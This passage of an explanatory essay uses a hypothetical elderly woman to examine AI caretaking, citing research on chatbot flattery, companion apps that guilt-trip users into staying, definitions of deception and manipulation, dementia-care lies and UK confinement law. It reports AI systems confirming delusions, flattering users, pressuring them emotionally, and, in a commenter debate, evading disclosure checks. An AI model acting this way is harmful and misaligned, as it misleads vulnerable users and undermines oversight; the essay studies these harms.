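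No group in the comparison received neutral advice, so some of the gap may have come from the critical model making people doubt themselves rather than from the flattering one making them surer. Cheng and colleagues did try neutral replies, but readers often took them as agreement. The participants also answered right after the chat, and nobody checked whether they came back, so the "dependence" in the title is based on what they said they would do. Companies have since replaced most of the models, so the percentages apply to an earlier generation.

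Advice that isn't flattering can also fail to help. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Luettgau and others in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice but did not end up with better well-being.

### What real conversations contain

Experiments cannot show how often this happens in ordinary use. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, looked for it in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) call an interaction disempowering if it leads a person to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really hers, or act against her values.

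Under this definition, relying on a machine is not harmful in itself. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has a satellite navigator. By the same reasoning, Ruth loses nothing important if the system keeps track of her pill times. She might lose something important if it wrote all her messages to her daughter, because those messages are supposed to express what she thinks.

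The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what a person really values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". The stronger model's grades were within one level of human graders' more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

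Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the model confirmed delusions or made up information, occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). In some of these, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were being followed. The model usually flattered users and rarely invented information outright. But about 1 in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user, and the potential for harm was more common when users were more vulnerable.

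Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health, but in under 1% of those on software, which made up some 40% of the total. A caretaking system would spend nearly all its time on the riskier subjects. If Ruth talked to hers about her health ten times a day, and the 5% rate applied to her, she would have a conversation of this kind every other day on average. The rate surely varies from person to person, and hers could be well above or below 5%.

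Some conversations contained signs that harm had already occurred. In 0.048% of all conversations, people appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, they had taken actions that seemed not to be their own, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted, and some wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me". The study could detect such harm only if the person mentioned it in the same conversation, so these figures are probably too low.

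Sharma and colleagues then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to the average conversation. They also rated conversations above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they did not know it was false. Ratings fell well below average only when users had acted against their values or accepted a judgement that wasn't theirs, and these users often expressed regret.

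The theory of influence incentives predicts this result. Williams and colleagues had to assume that some real users reward this sort of behaviour, and the result is evidence that some do. It does not show that users prefer to be disempowered. People who ask whether their partner is a narcissist may give higher ratings than people whose code doesn't run, though the pattern held within each subject area. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a better reply.

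The share of rated conversations with such potential also rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but the rise was gradual, and the researchers could not separate the models' effect from changes in who rated conversations or how much people were willing to confide.

Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing unflattering results about its own product. It also supplied the data, the definitions and the grading model, so outsiders can reuse the published grading instructions but cannot repeat the analysis on the same conversations. For Ruth's purposes, the method's biggest limitation is that the model graded each conversation separately. One user in the study asked whether to shower or eat first. That may mean very little if it happened once, but it would mean a lot if the user asked every morning for six months, and this analysis could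 not show which was the case.

### Saying goodbye to a companion

Unlike Claude, a general assistant, companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai sell an ongoing relationship, and most earn more the longer people stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what these apps do when a user tries to leave.

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, and among some of the longest conversations, more than half did. A farewell gives the app a chance to respond before the person leaves.

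The researchers tested six popular apps with 1,200 farewells. They had GPT-4o play the user, chat for four exchanges and then say goodbye, and they recorded the app's next message. In 37% of cases, that message put emotional pressure on the user to stay. Some messages tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, and others mentioned something she would miss, such as a selfie the companion had just taken. One example reads, "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave." Only the apps' side of these conversations was real, although the abstract describes them as real farewells. The 37% therefore measures how the apps behaved after a brief chat with a simulated new user, and they may treat someone who has used them for two years differently.

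In follow-up experiments, 3,300 American adults received similar messages in controlled chats. The messages increased how much people engaged after saying goodbye by as much as 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The messages also made them feel manipulated and more inclined to give up the app, especially when the companion sounded needy or coercive.

A system that learned from Ruth's behaviour could mistake ten extra minutes after goodnight for a sign that she liked being asked to stay. The people in the experiment could leave and delete the app, but Ruth's system also runs her pill dispenser and front door, so she can't get rid of it just because it annoys her at bedtime.

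### Do companions make people less lonely?

De Freitas also co-wrote *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), which contains some of the best-known evidence in favour of companions. In its week-long experiment, people talked to a chatbot every day and reported feeling less lonely after each session. On most days, they also felt less lonely afterwards than people in a control group.

The control group's loneliness also fell over the week, which the study attributes to the repeated measurement, so the chatbot accounts for only part of the improvement. The analysis also included only people who completed all seven days, and those who disliked the chatbot may have dropped out. Still, participants underestimated how much the chatbot would help, so their expectations probably don't fully explain the relief.

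*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to chat with a companion chatbot or play word games. The experiment ran for three weeks, and a relationship with a chatbot takes about one week to form, according to earlier work cited in the paper. It found no significant overall effect on people's social lives. However, those who most wanted company tended to see the chatbot as more human, and people who saw it that way reported more effect on their relationships with friends and family. The overall result could therefore miss larger effects on the people most likely to want a companion, though the experiment did not randomly assign how human the chatbot seemed.

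In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a larger trial in which they asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Four of the eleven researchers worked at OpenAI and the rest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

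Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely but also spent slightly less time with other people. Every group used the chatbot, so either change could have come from the season or a holiday. The comparisons between groups are more reliable:

- With time spent held constant, people using either voice ended up less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. The differences in loneliness were tiny, at 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4.
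- The advantages of voice shrank or disappeared among people who used it longer each day. With the neutral voice, heavy users socialised less and showed more compulsive use than comparable people who typed.
- Personal topics left people slightly lonelier than free conversation but less dependent. This is awkward for anyone who assumes that intimate talk is what gets people hooked.

In the trial's most quoted result, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end, even after adjusting for how they were at the start. But participants chose how much to use it, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or a bad month may have led them to use it more. Most of them used it for only about five minutes a day, so the trial also provides little evidence about a companion that talks to someone all day.

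Their average age was 40, and nearly half had full-time jobs. The best-known figure for people closer to Ruth's situation comes from New York State's Office for the Aging, which had been giving the ElliQ robot to older residents who lived alone. In 2023, it announced a 95% reduction in loneliness among users. The agency was reporting on its own programme, in partnership with the company that makes the robot, and it had no comparison group of similar people without one. People who are very lonely when they enrol will often be less lonely a few months later even without a robot, and someone who wants to keep a free robot has a reason to speak well of it.

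ElliQ may still help. Some of its users barely speak to anyone, and a device that reminds them to drink water and asks how they slept could easily be better than silence. But settling the question would take a trial that follows older people for a year or more, randomly gives some the device and others something comparable, such as a weekly phone call from a volunteer, and is run by people who don't sell or distribute it. The trial should count visits and calls from family as well as asking about loneliness. Ruth might feel less lonely because the system is good company, while her daughter visits less often because Ruth seems fine, and a loneliness questionnaire would record only the first change.

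### The rules for companion chatbots

California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet someone's social needs over repeated interactions, but exempts customer-service bots and simple voice assistants that don't sustain a relationship. It would probably cover a system that chats with Ruth every day and remembers her sister's name.

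Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a published procedure for responding to talk of suicide or self-harm, including referral to a crisis service. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind her at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that she should take a break, and they must take steps to keep sexual material from her. From July 2027, they must report each year on crisis referrals. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for her actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

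The law does little about flattery or pressure to stay. An early version of the bill would have restricted rewards designed to keep people engaged, but legislators removed that part. The main protection for adults is disclosure, and in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, telling people that advice came from an AI did not make it less influential. Ruth may know that her companion is a machine and still be swayed when it takes her side against her daughter.

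China regulates the relationship itself more directly. Its rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported, in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*, that the two companies would withdraw some features beforehand. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published in December 2025 shows how much further it was prepared to go than California, although Chinese drafts often change before they become final. Under its terms, providers:

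- could not make replacing human contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence a design goal;
- had to remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use;
- had to offer an easy way out of emotional companionship services, and stop when the user asked to leave;
- had to have a person take over the conversation if a user spoke explicitly of suicide;
- had to help elderly users name an emergency contact, and could not imitate their relatives.

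The provision on leaving covers the tactics De Freitas and colleagues recorded. The ban on imitating relatives would stop Ruth's system from using her late husband's voice to calm her at night, even if she found it comforting. An emergency contact is useful if Ruth falls, but it also gives the system someone to report to, and the draft contained much less about what she could stop it from sharing.

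## How can honest advice be told from manipulation, and is a comforting lie ever allowed?

A regulator that forbids companies to control users' psychology, as China's draft did, needs to be able to tell control from advice. So does an engineer who wants Ruth's system to mention the ice but never invent a storm. Deception is the easier part, because researchers have already defined it in a way that a computer can check.

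### A definition a computer can check

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed it in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition and apply it to two small games. An agent S deceives a target T about a claim $\phi$ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes $\phi$, and $\phi$ is false;
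3. S does not believe $\phi$.

The definition tests for belief and intention through behaviour, so that applying it doesn't require deciding whether a system has a mind. Someone believes $\phi$ if she acts as though she had seen that it was true, and would have acted differently if she had seen that it was false. S intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. The test is whether S would accept the other policy if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

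In the first game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and an opponent who sees the move decides whether to attack. The opponent wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points if it isn't attacked and 1 point for the move that suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). The opponent attacks if it sees a retreat but not if it sees a defence. A weak signaller therefore gets 1 point for retreating and 2 for defending, so it bluffs by defending. If the opponent were never going to attack, retreating would earn 3 points and defending still 2, so the weak signaller would retreat. This shows that it bluffs in order to prevent the attack, as the definition of intention requires.

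The storm story meets all three conditions. Ruth takes her coat off, as she would if she had seen a storm, but there is no storm, and the system does not think there is one. If she were certain to stay in anyway, the system would lose nothing by telling her the sky was clear.

Under this definition, the system can deceive Ruth with a true statement or by staying silent. It could tell her that there are gale warnings tonight when they are for a coast 400 miles away. It could also keep quiet when a broken gutter drips down the window and she concludes that it is pouring. It usually corrects her about the weather, but tonight it doesn't because she has hung up her coat. Silence counts as deception only by comparison with a policy of speaking up, however, and someone has to choose that policy. If the policy were to correct every mistake, a friend who tactfully let some pass would count as deceptive.

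The third condition does not require S to believe that $\phi$ is false. If the system tells Ruth that her daughter is on her way with no idea where the daughter is, it can be deceiving her, whereas an honestly mistaken system is not. The test for belief is less satisfactory. If Ruth will go to bed at ten either way, a false report that her sister is out of hospital changes nothing she does, so this definition does not count it as deception, though most people would.

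Sahbane and colleagues tried two ways of training a signaller not to deceive. One removes the signaller's influence on the target's decision during training, so it cannot learn to exploit that influence. This worked in the first game. In the second, the target bets on one of three numbers that only the signaller can see. The signaller earns points when the bet is right, but one time in ten it can earn more by getting the target to bet on a particular wrong number. It can earn points only by influencing the target, so without influence it learned nothing. Training a system this way would remove its reason to tell Ruth about the storm, but also its reason to tell her about the ice.

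The other method, shielding, starts from a policy the designers know is honest. It accepts a better-scoring replacement only if a check of every possible situation finds no deception. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games. But each game lasts one move and has only a few possible situations, and nobody could list every situation that might arise in Ruth's kitchen.

The second game also gives reason to doubt that Ruth's trust is evidence that the system deserves it. In that game, a signaller that lies whenever lying benefits it is still right nine times in ten, and the target's best response is to keep believing it.

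### True stories about broken hips

Companion apps don't have to tell people anything false to make them feel guilty for saying goodbye, so a ban on deception would not stop manipulation. Manipulation changes what someone believes, wants or does by bypassing or misusing her judgement. Most disagreement is about what counts as misuse.

Suppose the pavement is icy and Ruth is about to go out. The system could tell her about the ice, or it could tell her one true story after another about women her age who broke a hip, went into hospital and never came home. Either approach might keep her in without telling her anything false.

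Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, reviews attempts to distinguish good counsel from manipulation and finds none that would work for the hypothetical AI he studies, which is modelled on the human brain. He thinks people's intuitions about manipulation depend on a mistaken view of free will, in which a person's will has no earlier cause. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the press back to Bob's will and regard Ahmed as his instrument. But everybody's wants have earlier causes, such as hormones, upbringing and recent conversations. The better a machine can predict a person, the less sense it can make of the idea that a choice was really hers. Byrnes adds that people tend to call influence "counsel" when they approve of it and "manipulation" when they don't.

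Some commenters on the review thought this went too far. One pointed out that Ward's definition describes deception in terms of beliefs and preferences, without mentioning free will. Byrnes replied that the discussion of free will was background, meant to make readers take seriously the possibility that no sound definition of manipulation exists. His case therefore depends on whether the particular candidate definitions fail.

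### Where should the line go?

The simplest proposed test is to compare what Ruth wants after the conversation with what she would have wanted if the system had done nothing. In 2024 Max Harms, who also works on AI alignment, suggested penalising any difference as a stopgap. He admitted that this would discourage a machine even from discussing the history of philosophy. Byrnes objected that learning plain facts also changes what people want.

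Harms replied that he meant only terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. A machine could tell him that a shop was closed, which would change his plan to go there. It should not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him "intense stories about the suffering of pigs", unless it was offsetting some other pressure on him. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated his objection, but said he had no good idea how to build such an abstract distinction into the AI he has in mind.

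Harms's distinction works well for the icy pavement. News of the ice changes Ruth's plan for tonight, whereas the hip stories may leave her dreading every walk. But the false storm story also changes only her plan, so this criterion would need a separate rule against deception. It also rules out some influence that people are glad to have had. Many people, for example, care about animals because someone once told them a harrowing true story. Like Kanwal and Tran's limit on influence, it also protects other influences on Ruth's wants, such as a man who rings every afternoon to persuade her to leave him her house.

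Another possible baseline is what Ruth would conclude with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. Influence would count as counsel if it moved her towards those conclusions and as manipulation if it moved her away. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but he doubts that such reflection has a definite result and wonders whether a person would go mad doing it. A more ordinary fault is that the test ignores how Ruth is brought to a conclusion. On a night when a clear-headed Ruth would stay in, the storm story would count as counsel because it moves her towards her own considered view.

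One commenter described, with low confidence, a more ingenious version from ARC, a research group. The machine would consider everything it might do and all the later selves that could result, and it would take an action only if those selves, taken together, approved of it. For example, an advertisement might be so persuasive that anyone who sees it wants a world full of paperclips. Most of the later selves would never have seen it and would hate that world if it were honestly described to them, so the machine would not show the advertisement. This prevents an influence from being approved only by the selves it changed, and unlike ParetoUD it does not give every possible self a veto. But the result depends on how much weight each possible action gets, and the later Ruths may be worse judges than the present one.

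Perhaps advice is honest when the system gives her the relevant facts and has no stake in what she decides. Byrnes says this fits ordinary intuitions well, but he rejects it because he wants AI to discover strange and important things and explain them. Such an AI has to keep working on its explanation until people understand, and changing what they understand will often change what they want. As a compromise, a commenter suggested that the AI aim for people to understand the evidence fully, but not for them to reach any particular verdict.

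The compromise looks workable for Ruth because ice is easy to explain. The system could continue until she can describe the pavement and then stop, whatever she does with her coat. But if the reward function deducts 300 points when Ruth falls, the system has a strong incentive to influence her decision, and it will select and time its true facts accordingly. Its designer would have to score conversations on what she understood and leave falls out of that score, although preventing falls is probably why her daughter bought the system. Good intentions are not enough either, because, as another commenter observed, a sincere believer in a conspiracy theory also just wants you to understand.

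A limit on the size of the system's effects could block good advice and still allow manipulation. The reason for such a limit is that changing a person's goals usually changes a lot else, but Byrnes points out that true information can have large effects too. Telling Ruth that she should see a doctor about a lump may change her whole year, and few things the system says will be more valuable. Complimenting her new slippers every night may keep her ordering more, though each compliment has almost no effect by itself.

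If every definition fails, a machine could learn to copy people's overall sense of which conversations are good and which are bad. Byrnes regards this as giving up on a definition, and he worries that a machine with goals of its own could slowly shift the culture whose judgement it had copied. Other commenters were less gloomy, because people recognise clear cases, and consent can turn an attempt to change someone into therapy or coaching. A reader replied to one of them that quite a few people who agree to therapy or coaching later feel manipulated by the therapist or coach.

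Byrnes says that whether advice is manipulative should be judged beforehand, because a brainwashed person will be happy afterwards about having been brainwashed. Many participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues described a flattering chatbot as objective or fair, so the judges should probably include people outside the conversation.

One test is whether Ruth would accept the influence if the system disclosed it. This test doesn't require a theory of what she really wants. The system can safely say, "I mentioned the ice because I thought you'd forgotten it," but it would be harder to say, "I told you about those women because frightened people stay at home."

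Two commenters disagreed about whether a very capable AI could get around this. One imagined an AI that likes pink ponies and has instructions to report anything its user might consider manipulative. The AI admits that it keeps describing possible futures in ways that make ponies sound wonderful, so the user can tell it to stop. The other thought such an AI would steer the user away from asking, arrange for someone else to ask, or choose methods that sounded harmless when described honestly. The first replied that an AI that wanted to follow the instruction would use all its intelligence to detect violations. That may be true, but it assumes training has already produced such an AI.

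Disclosure also has more ordinary problems for Ruth. An influence can keep working after she knows about it, as it did when Cheng and colleagues told people that their advice came from an AI. The test therefore has to be whether she accepts the influence once she knows, rather than whether it stops working. She may also forget a disclosure within days, so the system would have to repeat it or tell someone else as well.

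Giving the AI a different goal does not avoid the problem. Jacob Cannell argued in 2022 that AI should aim to empower people, which roughly means increasing what they can bring about by their own actions. Byrnes suspected him of assuming that a powerful AI would work out what it means for itself not to be manipulated and then apply that idea to humans. Cannell replied that this was not quite his view. He expects powerful AI to seek control of its own environment, but says that this alone would make it dangerous. He added that empowering people is different from not manipulating them, and that manipulation might sometimes be the best way to increase their long-term potential. He thinks every approach to alignment faces this trade-off, as parents do with their children.

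The table applies the criteria to three things the system might say on an icy night.

| Criterion | "The pavement is icy" | True stories about broken hips | The storm story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her terminal values stay as they would have been without the system | Passes | Fails if she comes to dread walking | Passes |
| She moves towards what she would conclude on ideal reflection | Passes | Passes if a clear-headed Ruth would stay in | Passes if a clear-headed Ruth would stay in |
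| The system wants her to understand but has no stake in her decision | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| The effect on her is small | Passes | Passes if it lasts one night | Passes |
| People outside the conversation approve | Passes | People will disagree | People will disagree |
| She would accept the influence if she knew about it | Passes | Probably fails | Fails |

Only the tests of indifference and disclosure pass the warning and would probably fail the other two. Neither is the definition Byrnes wants, which would have to hold up even when a machine much cleverer than people searched it for loopholes. A manufacturer can still use both tests to review what its current product says to people like Ruth, which is a much easier job.

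### "When will he be home?"

Suppose several years have passed and Ruth's memory is much worse. At six in the evening, she asks the system when her husband, who died nine years ago, will be home.

Human carers face questions like this every day, and they often lie. Murray, Thompson and colleagues (2024), in *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies*, report on two hospital wards in north-east England for people with moderate to severe dementia. The lead researcher worked there as a staff nurse and wrote down anything staff told patients that was not the whole truth. Over 338 hours, this came to 250 untruths from 63 members of staff, or about one every 80 minutes. The researchers sorted them into six kinds:

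- **Blatant lies**, the largest group. A nurse gave a patient paracetamol and called it "a little drink".
- **Avoidance.** A man asked for his dead wife, and a nurse said she hadn't seen her but would let him know as soon as she did.
- **Going along with the patient.** A woman detained under the Mental Health Act said that her friend, a barrister, was coming from Leeds. A healthcare assistant said they would make him a cup of tea.
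- **Props**, such as fake money for a man who was shouting for his money, or soft toys that staff treated as live animals.
- **Familiarity.** Staff called a former ship's captain "Boss", as his crew had.
- **Banter**, such as "See you later, alligator", which deceived nobody.

None of the blatant lies was part of a care plan, and staff sometimes lied almost automatically, with no clear purpose. Murray and colleagues concluded that a lie's effect depended mainly on why and how the carer told it. Lies went well when carers told them warmly to meet the patient's needs, but not when they told them to get through the medicine round. One nurse insisted to a patient that her daughter had rung to say she must take her painkillers, and the patient later spat them out. Their conclusion should be treated with some caution because the researcher who judged a carer's motive had usually also seen how the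 patient reacted.

Other health workers lie for similar reasons. Most of the Brazilian speech and language therapists who answered the survey in *Therapeutic lying* had lied to people with dementia. They lied to calm patients, to get them to eat or take medicine, and to stop them from leaving the building, which is also the purpose of the storm story.

One person's lie can also put pressure on others to maintain it. *Care That Matters*, a study of dementia care, describes a nursing-home resident who had dressed to go out and was asking for her husband, who had died several years before. A carer told her he was at the cottage with their son. Staff said they felt forced to lie when relatives had already hidden the truth. If Ruth's daughter tells her that her husband is working late, the system will have to support the story, contradict it or change the subject.

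*To Lie or Not to Lie* (Casey, Lynch and colleagues, 2020) reports on focus groups in Ireland with 14 people with memory problems and 18 carers. All of them thought it unacceptable to lie with intent to deceive, but acceptable to tell a "good lie" in certain circumstances. These answers are hard to reconcile, since a good lie usually works by deceiving. Perhaps people object less to false statements than to carers who make them for their own convenience.

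*What Is Truth?*, an inquiry by the British charity the Mental Health Foundation, concluded that carers should always begin with the truth but need not keep repeating it when it distresses someone. There are several possible responses between the whole truth and a lie, and the inquiry treated lying as the last resort. Murray and colleagues, who summarise the inquiry, note that many care staff admit to lying even when it breaches their codes of practice.

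### The robot seal

A machine can also mislead people about what it is. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2002 that a person must delude herself about her relationship with a robot pet to benefit much from it. He thought this breaches a weak duty to see the world accurately, and concluded that designing robots to encourage the delusion is wrong.

The best-studied example is PARO, a robot that looks like a baby harp seal, moves its head and flippers, and coos when someone strokes it. *Increasing efficiency and well-being*, a systematic review of care devices, found seven studies that reported significant benefits for well-being, including two on loneliness and three on mood.

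Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, ran a larger and better-controlled trial with 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes in Queensland. They randomly assigned each home to give residents time alone with PARO, time alone with a plush toy that looked like it, or their usual care. The 15-minute sessions took place three afternoons a week for ten weeks. PARO improved mood and reduced agitation more than usual care did, but it did better than the plush toy only at keeping people engaged.

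This is some evidence against Sparrow's view. If residents benefited because they believed the seal was alive, one that moves and coos should have improved their mood more than one that lies still. The comparison is not decisive, because some people with dementia may mistake a soft toy for a live animal too. But people can also enjoy a toy while knowing what it is, as the patients on Murray's wards enjoyed banter. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, a review of technology for people with dementia, describes a further analysis of this trial's PARO group, in which residents with less cognitive impairment and agitation benefited more. These residents were presumably less likely to mistake PARO for a live animal.

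Success with such a robot is also easy to mismeasure. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, a meta-analysis, reports that a 2018 study of PARO by Moyle and others found a greater reduction in step counts, by day and by night. Fewer steps could mean less anxious pacing, but they could also just mean less walking, which Ruth enjoys.

PARO also never claims anything. Ruth's system talks, so it can tell her that it missed her while she was out, and she can ask whether that is true. It has to respond when she asks about her husband.

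### Should it lie to her?

If Ruth asks about her husband three times an evening, a system that always answers plainly will tell her more than a thousand times a year that he is dead. Each time she may grieve as if she had just found out, and she will forget within an hour, too soon to come to terms with it. A lie spares her this and does little obvious harm. Murray and colleagues also argue that a person's story is part of her identity, so joining her in it can protect her dignity. *The use of therapeutic untruths by learning disability nursing students* reports the argument that the duty to do good and prevent harm may sometimes require an untruth.

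The same paper reports that opponents call the practice a fundamental betrayal of trust, or even a form of abuse. Their objection is stronger while Ruth's memory loss is mild. She might remember that the system said he was at work, ring his old office, and learn of his death from a stranger. She might also stop believing what the system tells her about her pills, because the same voice told her he was at work.

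A caretaking system also has less excuse for lying than a nurse does. The nurse can see Ruth's face and decide whether to lie that evening, and a colleague may overhear and object. A manufacturer's rule would apply in thousands of homes, usually with nobody else in the room. If the manufacturer trains the system to keep Ruth calm, it will be rewarded both for lies that spare her grief and for lies that avoid trouble over her tablets. Once it learns that lying about her husband works, it may well lie about other things, such as the front door.

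This is a reason not to let a machine that controls Ruth's pills and door lie to her, provided it has something better to say. It doesn't show that a kind nurse on a dementia ward should never lie.

### Saying something kind that is also true

Carers often respond to the feeling behind a question without addressing the facts, which they call validation. When Ruth asks when her husband will be home, the system could say, "You're missing him tonight. What did you two like to do in the evenings?" Supporters of validation therapy say it is based on truth. Murray and colleagues found that in practice it often relied on untruths. For example, staff agreed with and reassured patients whose words they had not understood.

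The causal definition of deception helps to distinguish the honest reply from the deceptive one by whether the reply depends on her mistake. "I'll tell you as soon as I see him" can reassure her only if she thinks her husband is alive. She might welcome the question about their evenings even if she remembered his funeral.

The honest version does not always work. If Ruth lays a place for her husband and sits up waiting, she is acting on a false belief, and a system that keeps quiet about his death to keep her calm is deceiving her. The system might start with a related truth, such as how long she has lived on her own, rather than announce his death. If she asks directly whether he is dead, it should gently say yes, then keep talking with her or ring her daughter. The answer will sometimes hurt her. Murray and colleagues recorded only untruths, so we can't tell from their study how often a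 truthful reply would have worked as well.

Ruth can settle some of this in advance, while her memory loss is still mild. She might ask the system never to mention his death unless she asks directly, to tell her the truth every time, or even to lie. The lie would still be deception, but she would have known about the policy and accepted it, which she had not done with the lie about the storm.

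## When does protection become confinement?

Ruth could also ask the system in advance to keep the front door locked after midnight. Many people in care have never given such an instruction and may no longer be able to make the decision by the time somebody locks the door. The UK's highest court has ruled twice in twelve years on when this sort of care amounts to confinement, and its second ruling contradicts the first.

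Both answers interpret Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids depriving anyone of liberty except for listed reasons and by a lawful procedure, and entitles the person to a prompt review by a court. *Joanne Clement KC and Zoe Gannon successful in the Supreme Court* (2026), a note from 11KBW, the chambers of two barristers who acted for the government, lists three conditions for a deprivation of liberty: the person must be confined to a restricted space for a significant time, she must not have validly consented, and the state must bear some responsibility. The third condition could be met even if Ruth's daughter bought the system privately. *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland’s Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* (Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene, 2026), a summary of the second ruling, notes that it can be enough for public officials to know that a private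 party is confining someone.

Depriving a person of liberty can be justified, and carers may be able to keep the door locked, but they need authorisation, and independent people must check the arrangement regularly. The argument over what counts as a deprivation of liberty is therefore largely about who gets these outside checks.

### The gilded cage

In *P v Cheshire West and Chester Council* (2014), the UK Supreme Court considered the cases of three people who could not decide for themselves where to live. MIG, a young woman with a learning disability, lived with a foster mother she was devoted to, and went to college every day. She never tried to leave the house alone, but somebody would have stopped her if she had. Her sister MEG lived in a residential home, where staff sometimes restrained her and gave her tranquillisers. P, a man with cerebral palsy and Down's syndrome, lived in a staffed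 bungalow and often went out with a carer.

All seven judges found a deprivation of liberty in P's case, and four of the seven found one in the sisters' cases. Under the majority's "acid test", a person was deprived of her liberty if she was under continuous supervision and control and was not free to leave. Her contentment, the normality of her home and the arrangement's kind purpose were irrelevant.

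Lady Hale, who wrote the main judgment, argued that liberty must mean the same for disabled people as for everyone else. She reasoned that living under constant control in a place she could not leave would deprive her of her own liberty, so it deprived MIG of hers too, however pleasant the place was. Local Government Lawyer's *Landmark Supreme Court ruling sets out test on deprivations of liberty* quotes her best-known line, "A gilded cage is still a cage." She also thought people this vulnerable needed periodic independent checks. The three dissenting judges replied that nobody using ordinary language would say people living happily in a home like MIG's had lost their liberty.

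The test was easy to state and covered many people. Cornerstone Barristers' *The End of the ‘Acid Test’* (2026) reports that annual applications to authorise a deprivation of liberty in England and Wales rose from around 13,700 before the ruling to more than 330,000 by 2023/24, with long backlogs.

### Why the court changed its mind

In *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), decided on 2 June, seven judges of the UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled the acid test. Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to revise a code of practice so that people who lacked the legal capacity to decide about their care could still consent to it by showing that they were content. The court allowed the revision and replaced the 2014 definition.

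The main reason was that the European Court of Human Rights, whose interpretation of Article 5 the British court was trying to follow, had never used an acid test. The European Court looked at each person's whole situation, including the type, duration and effects of the restrictions and how carers imposed them. Supervision and being unable to leave still count, but neither is decisive. The judges held that their predecessors had also been wrong to ignore a person's lack of objection, the normality of her home, the purpose of the restrictions, and limits caused by her own condition.

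The court also had practical reasons. Kelly and colleagues report that it was concerned about unjust costs and about making an error that nobody else could correct, because public authorities cannot appeal to the European court. The judges understood the wish to guarantee everyone regular checks but did not consider it a good reason to stretch the definition.

In difficult cases, the test is now how close the situation is to confinement in a prison cell. Locking a care home's doors to stop residents who cannot look after themselves from wandering into the street has been described as a fairly limited restriction. If someone lives in her own home in accordance with her wishes, restrictions have to be more severe to count as confinement, such as a combination of restraint, medication and seclusion.

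The new account of consent matters most for a system like Ruth's. A person may lack the legal capacity to decide about her care and still validly consent to it. She needs to be aware of her surroundings, have a basic understanding of how she is living, and show that she accepts it. Compliance alone may not be enough, and nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt about her attitude. Her compliance also counts for less if she is taking sedatives that could suppress her objections.

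The judges reconsidered the two sisters' case and concluded that neither had lost her liberty. MIG was happy, and her life was as close to normal as possible. MEG had outbursts, but the judges did not think these outweighed the signs that she was happy where she lived. Her tranquillisers did not change their view, because staff had not given her the drugs to stop her forming an opinion about her home, and the drugs did not seem to have had that effect.

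### What the charities fear

Mencap, Mind and the National Autistic Society, which had all intervened in the case, condemned the ruling the same day. In a joint statement in Mind's *‘The biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation’* (2026), the charities argue that the ruling removes independent checks, advocacy and automatic legal aid from people who need them, and makes it easier for abuse to go unnoticed. They also warn that the law may now treat passivity as consent, even in someone under sedation.

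The warning about sedation goes further than the judgment, which treats sedation as a reason to doubt consent. Someone has to notice the sedation first, and the people who used to look for it may no longer visit. In *Rule of law* (Walker, 2026), Oliver Lewis, the charities' barrister, adds that a person may seem to consent because she depends on her carer and is afraid to say what she wants. But according to Mental Health Law Online's *AGNI summary*, Buckinghamshire Disability Service called the charities' reaction "kneejerk" and thought it too early to tell whether the ruling would help or harm disabled people.

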